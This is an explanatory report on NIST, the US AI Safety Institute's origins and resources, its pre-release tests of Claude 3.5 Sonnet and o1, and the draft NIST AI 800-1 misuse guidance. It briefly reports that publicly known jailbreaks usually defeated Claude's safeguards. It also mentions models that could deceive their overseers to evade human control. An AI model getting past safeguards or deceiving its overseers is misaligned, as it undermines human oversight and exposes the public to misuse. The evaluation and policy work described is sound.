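# NIST's measurement tradition and the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse risk

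## How NIST measures things and writes voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a science agency within the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's units of measurement, tests technologies ranging from building materials to encryption, and publishes technical guidance that is voluntary for most readers. In 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and advise the companies that build it. The institute's main guidance document, NIST AI 800-1, covers how developers can keep people from using powerful models to do deliberate harm. A draft came out in July 2024 and a revised version in January 2025. NIST had no power to make companies follow the guidance, which is normal for its publications and has been for most of the agency's history of more than a century.

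Congress founded the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to NIST's own history, American industry then had a second-rate measurement infrastructure that lagged behind those of the United Kingdom, Germany and other rivals. The agency's name lost the word "National" in 1903 and regained it in 1934, according to a NIST brochure on its first hundred years. The present name dates from 1988 and, according to NIST's *From 1901 to 2021* (2021), reflected an expanding mission and a renewed emphasis on the competitiveness of American industry.

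Its legal position has changed less. NIST (2001) described itself as a non-regulatory agency, and it still is one. It cannot license an AI model, fine its maker or order a recall. Even in weights and measures, its oldest line of work, state and county inspectors check the fuel pumps and grocers' scales. NIST keeps the reference weights and writes model rules, which the states have chosen to adopt.

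### Peanut butter and faces

Measurement science is the study of what a measurement represents, how uncertain it is, and whether other people can reproduce it. For example, NIST sells jars of peanut butter as Standard Reference Material 2387, with a certificate that lists the amounts of fats, vitamins, minerals and other constituents, each with a margin of uncertainty. A food laboratory buys a jar, measures the contents with its own equipment, and compares its results with the certificate. If the certificate gave 50 grams of fat per 100 grams, plus or minus 1, and the laboratory got 54, it would need to find the fault in its measurement process before testing products.

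The margin on the certificate is the *uncertainty*, the range in which the true value plausibly lies given everything that could have thrown the measurement off. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results when the laboratory, the staff and the equipment change. *Validity*, which is harder to pin down, means that a measurement captures what people take it to capture. A laboratory's figure for the fat in peanut butter is a valid measure of fat, but however precise it is, it is a poor measure of whether peanut butter is good for you.

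Validity is easy to establish for peanut butter because fat is a well-defined quantity. It is harder to establish for software, and NIST's longest experience with that problem comes from its face recognition tests, which began in 2000 and ran for most of their history under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies and universities submit their software, and NIST staff run it on the agency's own computers. The tests use large collections of photographs from sources such as visa applications and police bookings, which the developers never see. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

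The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold *t*, which the user chooses. The false match rate, FMR(*t*), is the share of pairs showing different people that score above *t*. The false non-match rate, FNMR(*t*), is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it. Raising *t* lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so a claim of "99 percent accurate" means very little without a stated threshold. NIST sets the threshold to produce a chosen false match rate, such as one in a million, and then compares developers on how often they miss a true match. If the software makes no false match in *n* independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of one false match in a million therefore takes about three million independent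 comparisons without a false match.

In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on some 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. For many of the algorithms, the false match rate differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and for some by a factor of more than a hundred, so a rate measured on one population was not a valid estimate for another. NIST published the figures but set no level that a product had to reach, leaving police departments, border agencies and legislators to decide how to respond.

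Because the photographs are secret, developers cannot tune their software to the test. But outside laboratories cannot repeat the test either, so outsiders have to trust a procedure they can only read.

All of this is harder for general-purpose AI models because nobody has agreed on the quantity to measure. In July 2024, NIST staff described "the generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety today". *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) highlights this passage in its summary of the agency's new publications.

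### Standards, guidelines and regulations

*The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009), a NIST primer for officials and industry, covers both physical measurement standards, which fix quantities such as mass and time, and documentary standards, which are written agreements on technical specifications, rules or definitions. Breitenberg illustrates the second kind with the Baltimore fire of February 1904, which burned for more than thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire companies came from as far away as New York, but many could not help because their hose couplings did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Twenty-three years later, crews from twenty neighboring towns saved Fall River, Massachusetts, where hydrants and couplings matched.

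People follow most American standards out of self-interest, without enforcement, because matching parts, such as couplings, are useful. Breitenberg put the number of these standards at about 50,000, from more than 600 private organizations, with the federal government as one participant among many. StandardsPortal explains that a law Congress passed in the 1990s directs NIST to move government agencies toward voluntary standards and away from ones that the government writes for itself.

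An agency writes a regulation under a power granted by Congress and can punish whoever breaks it. A guideline is advice on how to reach a goal, and readers may follow or ignore it. A standard, in the everyday sense, is precise enough that two people can agree on whether a product meets it, and it is voluntary unless someone with authority makes it mandatory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, uses the word more broadly in a circular that NIST quotes, counting guidelines, definitions and test methods as "standards". This is one reason people so often call NIST's advice "NIST standards".

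Breitenberg also distinguishes performance standards from design standards. For a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard sets the metal and the gauge. Performance standards leave room for new technology, but they are harder to write, and it is harder to establish that a product meets them. They also need a test method, which usually has to be written in the rigid design style so that others can reproduce the test. NIST's guidance on AI leans toward performance, naming outcomes and leaving the means to the developer. The field still largely lacks the rigid test methods that would let an outsider check those outcomes.

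### From mandate to final text

NIST has set out its procedure most fully for the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), its computer standards for government agencies. According to NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, work starts when Congress or the executive branch orders a standard, or when NIST itself sees a possible need for one. NIST announces its intention in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days. It later publishes a notice that summarizes the comments and links to the originals. NIST then publishes a draft, takes comments again, and either issues another draft or prepares the final text, which goes to the secretary of commerce for approval. Staff review each standard at least every five years, and withdrawing one also requires a notice and a round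 of comment.

Guidance usually goes through a similar cycle without the secretary's signature. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a clean case. Congress asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST put out a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, drafts in March and August 2022, and the finished text in January 2023. The framework sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The habit persists. On 24 November 2026 the institute's successor published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for comments by 22 February, ninety days later. ("SI" is super intelligence, the government's current term for advanced AI, and uplift is what a system adds to a person's own ability.)

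President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 shortened this cycle. It gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for developing and testing AI safely, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards" (Federal Register, 2023). NIST released a batch of documents on the day of the deadline, 26 July 2024, including the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. Comments on that draft were due by 9 September, about six weeks later.

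NIST considers outside comments but makes the final decision itself, whereas private standards bodies, at least in the model that Breitenberg describes, look for consensus and allow appeals. Miller's article gives a small example from the framework's supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security program at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller that numerous groups had asked NIST to add a category for risks to workers and the labor market, and that NIST had ignored them. But Newman was pleased that the final text included threat modeling, which earlier versions had lacked.

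### How voluntary text gains force

In computer security, NIST's advice can become mandatory. FIPS 200, a 2006 standard, sets minimum security requirements for federal systems. Under the procedure in the Federal Register (2006), an agency categorizes its systems and then selects controls for them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog that NIST issues as a guideline. Because agencies must follow the standard, the guideline is in practice mandatory too. OMB went further and required agencies to follow NIST guidance for everything except national security systems, as NIST noted at the time.

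Private companies with government contracts must also comply with the same federal security law, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, and so must state agencies that administer federal programs such as Medicaid and student loans. Other nongovernmental organizations may use the same publications voluntarily, according to a standard sentence that NIST includes in documents such as its guideline on cryptography.

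Regulators can adopt private standards by citing them in regulations. ASTM International's *Adoption, Reference and Use of Standards in the United States* (2016) gives the example of the federal workplace-safety agency, which adopted the National Electrical Code this way. It also describes milder forms of adoption, such as following a private body's standards unless someone shows a reason not to. Buyers can have much the same effect without any law. Breitenberg gives the example of hospitals, which worry about patient safety and lawsuits and so insist that equipment meet every relevant voluntary standard. A manufacturer that wants to compete has to comply.

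The Cybersecurity Framework of 2014 is the precedent people at NIST know best. After a cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate, President Obama signed an order in February 2013 that gave NIST a year to write a framework for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. NIST held a series of workshops, published a preliminary version in October and finished on time. The framework sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and pointed to existing standards for the details, so most companies already did some of what it described. Use was voluntary, but in May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives a business a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to the framework or to one of several alternatives.

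States soon passed similar laws tied to the AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defense if it had found and cured its own violation and was following the framework. Texas included a comparable defense in its 2025 AI law. Neither law requires anyone to adopt the framework, but a company that ignores it gives up some protection in court.

Under Executive Order 14110, the secretary of commerce was to require companies developing the most capable models to report to the government, among other things, the results of red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST". Red-teaming means structured attempts by testers to make a system fail or to get past its safeguards. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies were to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, which included help with biological weapons and a model's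 ability to copy itself. The guidance would have remained voluntary in name while shaping the contents of a compulsory report. That role depended on the order, and it ended when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

### Where the method breaks

NIST writes voluntary guidance slowly. The Cybersecurity Framework took a year under a presidential deadline, and the AI Risk Management Framework took about eighteen months from the first request for information. That pace is reasonable for a document that should last a decade. But the AI framework came out two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and NIST needed another eighteen months to publish the supplement on generative AI. By then the misuse guidance had reached its first draft, and six months later the executive order that had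 called for it was revoked.

NIST's work also depends on the goodwill of companies. Face-recognition developers submit software because a good ranking helps them sell it, and NIST can test only what they send. The same is true of advanced AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the institute's successor, describes its work with developers as based on voluntary agreements. Such agreements can yield a lot. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations and said that developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A regulator might have to go to court to get those versions. But companies can stop cooperating, and an agency that needs their consent has a reason not to publish what would annoy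 them. A large membership also doesn't guarantee much public activity. A consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to involve industry and researchers in this work grew to about 280 members, yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The worst failure in NIST's recent history came from another part of the government. In 2006 NIST published a guideline with several methods for generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make secret keys unpredictable. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, which also advises NIST on cryptography. It used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which "multiplying" a point by a number is easy but undoing the multiplication is practically impossible.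 The generator computed a new state *s′* = x(*sP*) from its secret state *s*, where x() takes a point's horizontal coordinate, and then output most of the bits of x(*s′Q*).

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed that anyone who knew a number *d* with *P* = *dQ* could predict all of the generator's later output after seeing one block. That person could try the 65,536 possibilities for the block's missing bits and recover the point *R* = *s′Q*. Multiplying by *d* gives *dR* = *s′dQ* = *s′P*, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next state. The published guideline did not explain where *P* and *Q* had come from.

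NIST left the method in place for another six years. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, and the *Times* linked the claim to this standard. NIST promptly advised against using the method, reopened the guideline for comment, and in 2014 dropped the method from its revised draft. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency held the number *d*, so that point remains disputed, but the lack of proof did little to limit the damage to NIST. Public comment had worked, in that outside cryptographers found and announced the flaw, but NIST had not acted on their findings. A panel of outside experts told NIST in 2014 that it should have enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

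### What counts as a dual-use model, and as misuse

The institute took its subject, dual-use foundation models, from Executive Order 14110. The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with such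 abilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions.

This definition depends on what a model can do, so applying it requires measuring the model's capabilities. The order's drafters evidently saw this difficulty. Until the Commerce Department could set a better test, the reporting duty would depend on the computing power used in training, which is easy to count. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

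*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of NIST AI 800-1, covers less than the definition does. It addresses the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security, and a note excludes accidental harms. A hospital's model that recommends a lethal dose by mistake would therefore fall outside the guidance, while a poisoner who asks the same model for that dose would be misusing it. The order's third example, a model that deceives its overseers, fits neither category well because there may be no human wrongdoer. The institute also left out smaller specialized models, though it acknowledged that people can misuse many of them.

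Misuse risk combines the probability that someone will use a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. The draft covers only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Both are hard to measure. An accident rate is a property of a system in its setting, and testers can estimate it by running the system many times. But the institute's staff wrote that misuse risk depends in part on the motives and resources of malicious actors and on society's defenses, so testing the model alone can't determine it.

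Readers will meet the body that wrote this draft under three names.

- November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST.
- June 2025: the institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- By October 2026: the center is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

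## Why the AI Safety Institute was placed inside NIST, and what that did to its work

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Two days later, while in Britain for an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would have an AI safety institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*.

The order gave a list of tasks to the secretary of commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST. It did not mention an institute, which the department created to help carry out those tasks. NIST therefore had the work before the institute was announced, and placing the institute elsewhere would have separated it from its assignments. In the Commerce Department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the press release that accompanied Harris's announcement, Secretary Gina Raimondo promised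 to "build on NIST's long history of developing standards".

Section 4.1(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a 270-day deadline for five tasks, two of which were to supplement documents that NIST had already written. Miller summarized most of what NIST had ready when the deadline arrived on 26 July 2024.

| Task in section 4.1(a) | State of the work at the deadline |
|---|---|
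| A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Final text, with more than 200 suggested actions under twelve kinds of risk |
| A companion to NIST's framework for writing secure software, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Final text |
| An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | Evaluation programs under way |
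| Guidelines for red-teaming, including guidelines for assessing and managing dual-use foundation models | First draft of NIST AI 800-1 |
| Testing environments, developed with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Dioptra, free software that measures how much an attack degrades an AI system |

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said five days later that the government had not missed a single deadline under the order. For the misuse guidance, this is true only if a draft counts as meeting the deadline. The order also covered the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use models in general, a wider subject than deliberate misuse.

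The Commerce Department could have put the institute in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and has legal powers over companies. It chose NIST, a measurement agency, instead. Section 4.2 of the order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make developers report on their most capable models. That job went to the bureau, which proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports.

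A year after the order, a National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, both before and after a model's release (White House, 2024). By late April 2025 the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models (the most capable at the time) before their release. The tests would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. By the same date the institute also had to issue guidance on measuring such capabilities, checking that safeguards work, and dealing with harassment and impersonation. It had to report to the president every year, and other agencies had to send it the results of their own tests within 30 days of finishing them.

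The memorandum also limited the institute's role. The testing requirement applied "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute would have been excused if the companies refused. Its share of the work was unclassified. The Energy Department led on nuclear risk, the NSA was to build a capacity for classified cyber testing, and agencies that wanted AI for national security purposes remained responsible for evaluating it themselves.

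### The argument over NIST as a home

Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, gave the simplest reason for the choice in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024): "We've been working with companies for decades." In the same article Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-led the Senate AI Caucus, said NIST served every part of government and might be "one of the more efficient ways to actually deliver those technical services". By then, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were asking Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Companies seldom lobby for a body that will examine them, so this is good evidence that they trusted NIST and did not expect the institute to burden them much.

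Kelly presented the institute's lack of enforcement powers as an advantage. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, she said existing regulators could deal with AI in lending or hiring. She said frontier models were "so new and so dynamic" that the institute had to be nimble, which was one reason it was not a regulator. She also thought NIST's long record of basic research suited a body that would do research, run tests and write guidance at once, with each informing the others.

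Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why companies needed a government institute if they already had a commercial reason to be safe. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, that protecting national security was a core job of government, and that laboratories and nonprofits were all producing different best practices. Allen later illustrated how safety helps sales by saying that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. The comparison fits faults that hurt the customer better than it fits misuse, where the buyer may be the attacker and the victims are strangers who bought nothing. A company still has its reputation to protect, and it may fear regulation or lawsuits, but its customers' caution does not push it toward safety as it does in the car market. Companies therefore have a weaker commercial incentive to follow voluntary guidance on misuse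 than voluntary guidance on, say, fire hoses, where buyers want the parts to fit.

Critics publicly discussed NIST's funding more than its pace or its lack of legal powers, and some of the best evidence on pace comes from people who admired the agency. Bill Phillips, a Nobel laureate at NIST, told Bloomberg Government that its leaders were happy for scientists to "explore things that may not pay off for a long time". That policy is excellent for a physics laboratory but was awkward for a group with 270 days to finish its work. Kelly said her task was to build a "nimble startup" inside the government, and that the institute would have to revise its guidance on a fast timetable because government typically publishes a document and considers the job done.

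Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, told VentureBeat in March 2024 that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He wanted the institute to use NIST's strengths without changing the agency's mission. His concern was the opposite of the complaint about slowness, since an institute that moved as fast as the AI industry might publish measurements that NIST's own scientists would not defend.

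### Money and staff

In March 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute, VentureBeat reported. If one employee costs roughly $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full amount would cover about forty people for a year and leave nothing for computing. Britain had by then committed £100 million to the body that became its AI safety institute.

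A larger figure that circulated in 2024, $47.7 million, was an increase NIST had requested for the following budget year that could have supported the institute, according to Techsooper (2024), a blog that reposted a *Washington Post* analysis. Advocacy groups and technology companies wrote to Congress in support of the request. Congress had not passed a regular budget for that year by March 2025, when it extended existing spending levels instead, so the $47.7 million should not be counted as money the institute had.

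NIST itself was also short of money. Locascio told Congress that the reduced budget for 2024 had made NIST freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programs, according to the American Institute of Physics. Physics World's *From 'national treasure' to 'failing facilities'* reported that a National Academies panel had found roughly two-thirds of NIST's facilities in Maryland and Colorado below acceptable standards. According to a Daily Caller News Foundation summary, staff and officials told the *Washington Post* about black mold, repeated blackouts and unreliable internet connections. The institute was a small addition to an agency of about 3,400 employees.

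The institute's leaders came from inside and outside NIST. Kelly had worked on economic policy at the White House and was one of the main people behind the domestic parts of the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named both in February 2024, and Kelly said in it that her first priority was carrying out the order's tasks. In April Raimondo added five more people, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich as senior advisor, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

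Christiano was the contentious choice. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and he was known for worrying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In March, before his appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. The article claimed they feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put much of its money into preventing AI disasters. The article also alleged that the department had rushed the hiring.

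All of this came from two anonymous sources. VentureBeat named no scientist who had objected, and it had not yet heard back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* (the headline is mistaken, since Kelly ran the institute), treated the opposition as rumor and called the VentureBeat article controversial. Kaushik, the only named expert in the original story, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's tasks on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Some unease among NIST scientists is plausible, since the institute's subject was far from the agency's usual ones. But the evidence for a revolt is thin, and Christiano took up the post.

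A dispute about procedure is better documented, though the public learned of it through Politico's reporting. In December 2023 members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, criticizing its lack of transparency and its failure to announce a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. NIST's reputation depends on open procedure, and it drew this criticism within two months of the institute's founding.

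Locascio left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. Fortune (2025) noted that neither NIST nor the institute then had a permanent head. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, and NIST expected to lose about 500 people. By early 2026, NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions, according to CyberScoop (2026).

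### What the institute could get without compulsion

In May 2024 the institute published a strategy that, according to NIST's release, was based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance that science, spread good safety practices and support the organizations that work on them. The strategy relied on others' cooperation, because the institute had no other way to learn what was inside a company's unreleased model or to get its advice adopted. The institute also set up a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the companies and to the engineers it hoped to hire.

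The consortium was the broadest form of cooperation. NIST called for members on 2 November 2023, a day after the institute's announcement, and launched the group the following February. Kelly described its members as civil society groups, universities, AI laboratories and firms in fields such as health care and finance. By July 2024 it had task forces on biosecurity, safeguards and the use of the AI Risk Management Framework. Membership gave the institute free expertise and gave companies an early look at the institute's thinking, but it did not give the institute any models to test.

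For that it needed agreements with individual developers. Kelly said in July 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing, but the signed agreements it announced on 29 August, which settled the terms of access, covered only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to their major new models before and after public release, work with the companies on research into evaluating them, and give feedback on possible safety improvements together with its British counterpart. FedScoop pointed out that the institute already had the agreements it needed when the memorandum called for tests of at least two models that October.

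The companies had good reasons to cooperate as well. The government could provide knowledge they lacked, such as what intelligence agencies know about hostile hackers, and a favorable result from an outside tester is worth more than one from the company's own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic could also show Congress that voluntary testing worked. Most of these reasons hold only as long as the tests do not lead to a costly delay.

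### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes jointly published two reports under the agreements before the end of 2024. The first, on 19 November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. The second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, whose full version was released on 5 December. The testers had access to both models before release.

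The institutes compared each new model with "reference models" that were already available by giving them the same tasks. For Claude, the reference models were its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The tasks covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the report on Claude had a fourth part on safeguards. When a task called for it, the testers ran the model as an agent, using software that let it take actions such as running commands, read the results and try again.

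The US institute's cyber test used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into a system or crack a code to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 of them (32.5 percent), and the best reference model solved 14 (35 percent). If the 40 challenges are a sample of all the challenges someone might set, the standard error of a score of 35 percent is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, and the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 15 points either way. The difference of one challenge is therefore too small to show which model is better.

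o1 solved 18 challenges, or 45 percent, against 14 for the best reference model. These scores are within each other's margins of error too, but both models faced the same challenges, so it is fairer to compare them challenge by challenge. The testers reported that o1 solved everything that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It was therefore ahead of the best reference model on four challenges and behind on none. A fair coin lands the same way four times in a row one time in eight, so the lead is suggestive but well short of proof.

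In biology, the US institute found that Claude did worse than human experts on most types of laboratory research questions but better at manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and that access to software tools helped it. It found that o1 performed similarly to the reference models, but did better on some tasks when it had tools. These questions test knowledge that legitimate biologists use every day. Neither report established how much either model would help someone make a weapon, which was the executive order's concern.

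The clearest finding was that Claude's built-in safeguards usually failed when the US testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The institutes said this matched earlier research on other AI systems. A regulator might have asked Anthropic to fix the problem before release, but the institute could only share and publish its findings. It gave them to the company before the release and published them four weeks after.

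The institutes called their findings preliminary and gave no verdict on whether either model was safe to release. NIST had followed the same policy with face recognition software, publishing error rates without setting a pass mark. For the AI models, though, there was also no agreed score at which a model would become dangerous, so the institute could not have set a pass mark on scientific grounds.

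### How much the placement explains

Biden's executive order explains much of the institute's measurement work and voluntary advice, apart from any influence of NIST's culture as a measurement agency. The order called for "guidelines" on dual-use foundation models and set the July 2024 deadline. Kelly had helped write the order and then ran the institute that carried it out. A new White House office given the same text would also have produced advice on dual-use models by the summer of 2024.

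The order's wording does not explain why the guidance concentrated on deliberate misuse, since its definition of a dual-use model included one that evades human control by deception. The wording also does not explain the guidance's form. The order asked for procedures that would let developers conduct red-teaming tests, but NIST AI 800-1 sets objectives and recommended practices for managing risk throughout a model's life. It resembles the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST released it for public comment, as it usually does with guidance. This is what one would expect from an agency that had spent years building such frameworks. The science was also too immature for detailed test procedures, because the field had not settled on what to test.

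It is also hard to separate the effect of the order from the effect of placing the institute inside NIST. The White House chose NIST knowing what the agency did, so the order's text partly reflects the agency. The same section similarly matched work to the Energy Department, which runs weapons laboratories, by directing it to build evaluation tools for nuclear, biological and other threats. The repeal of the order in January 2025 offers a cleaner comparison, because work of this kind should have stopped if the order had been the whole explanation. NIST's list of releases shows that the renamed center went on to publish documents on the statistics of AI evaluations (NIST AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI systems after deployment (NIST AI 800-4), along with tests of Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump administration had given the center new instructions, but measurement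 and voluntary guidance continued after the order that had first required them was repealed.

The institute's budget explains the scale of its testing better than the kind of testing it did. With around $10 million, it tested two models in a handful of areas, used public challenges for much of the work and shared the effort with Britain. A larger budget would have bought more testers and more private test questions, but not a legal right to see a model. The British institute had far more money and also relied on companies' consent. It sat in an ordinary government department rather than a standards agency, and it put most of its early effort into testing and into tools such as Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations. In 2024 it issued no general guidance for developers on the scale of NIST AI 800-1. This fits the idea that NIST's influence led the American institute toward written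 guidance, but the order could explain the difference equally well, because nobody had given the British institute a list of guidelines to write.

The institute's dependence on companies' consent best explains which companies took part in the tests, when the institutes saw the models, and why Anthropic could sell Claude whatever the testers found. It explains almost nothing about the guidance, which the institute could write without seeing any company's unreleased model. The institute would also have needed consent if it had been placed nearly anywhere else. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security, which could draw on the Defense Production Act, was going to collect reports about models and their test results, and Section 4.2 gave it no clear right to run its own tests on a company's model. Only Congress could have settled whether the bureau had that right, and it had not.

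Being placed inside NIST therefore affected the form of the guidance and who wrote it more than its subject or the institute's access. It also made the institute easy to change. In early 2025 Brookings, the Washington think tank, described the institute as vital but established at NIST only "on a temporary basis".

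## The draft's seven objectives, from threat profile to public reporting

The second draft of NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, sets seven objectives for developers: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, mitigate it before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose these practices. The order roughly follows a model's life cycle, although the institute expects developers to repeat steps as they learn more.

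Each objective has four layers. The *objective* itself is a target outcome. The *practices*, 20 across the seven objectives, are suggested ways of reaching that outcome. Each practice has *recommendations*, more than 90 in total, on details that often decide whether the practice works. The *documentation* layer gives examples of records that could show whether and how a developer carried out the practice, and how well it worked.

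Practice 1.2, under the objective of identifying misuse risk, is to write a list of threat profiles before training the model. Its recommendations cover what goes into a profile and include drawing on real cases and expert opinion. The documentation consists of the list, an explanation of how staff chose the profiles and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating them.

The documentation lets outsiders check a company's claim to follow the voluntary guidance, which they could not do if the company said only that it takes misuse seriously. If a company claims to follow Practice 1.2, for example, an auditor can ask for the list, compare its date with the start of training, and later see whether an attack that happened was on it. Developers may replace any practice with their own method, but the institute then suggests keeping similarly detailed records and explaining why the method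 works at least as well.

These records can show that a company did the work, which doesn't establish that the model is safe. The institute lets developers keep records for internal use or share sensitive ones only with national security authorities, and nobody outside the company has a right to see them. In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that vague documents easily fail to serve their purpose (CDT, 2025). It asked the institute to explain what each record is for, because a report for outsiders needs a different form from an internal log. The draft suggests 36 records but seldom specifies who should read them.

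### Forecasting misuse before the model exists

Objective 1 begins before training, so under Practice 1.1 the developer forecasts the planned model's abilities from proxies, which are similarly capable models already deployed. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse the proxies, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. It then records how it expects the planned model to differ from the proxies and how uncertain that forecast is. If the model might have a dangerous ability, the institute suggests testing more often during development and preparing more mitigations.

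If a company plans a model for programmers and the closest proxy can find simple flaws in software, the company might reasonably forecast that the new model will find somewhat harder ones. The method is weakest for the most capable models, because no deployed model is as capable as the planned one. The institute acknowledged that the amount of data, computing power and parameters is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. In its comments on the first draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, said the uncertainty in such predictions might be too large for them to inform decisions at all. It suggested that developers keep a track record of their predictions.

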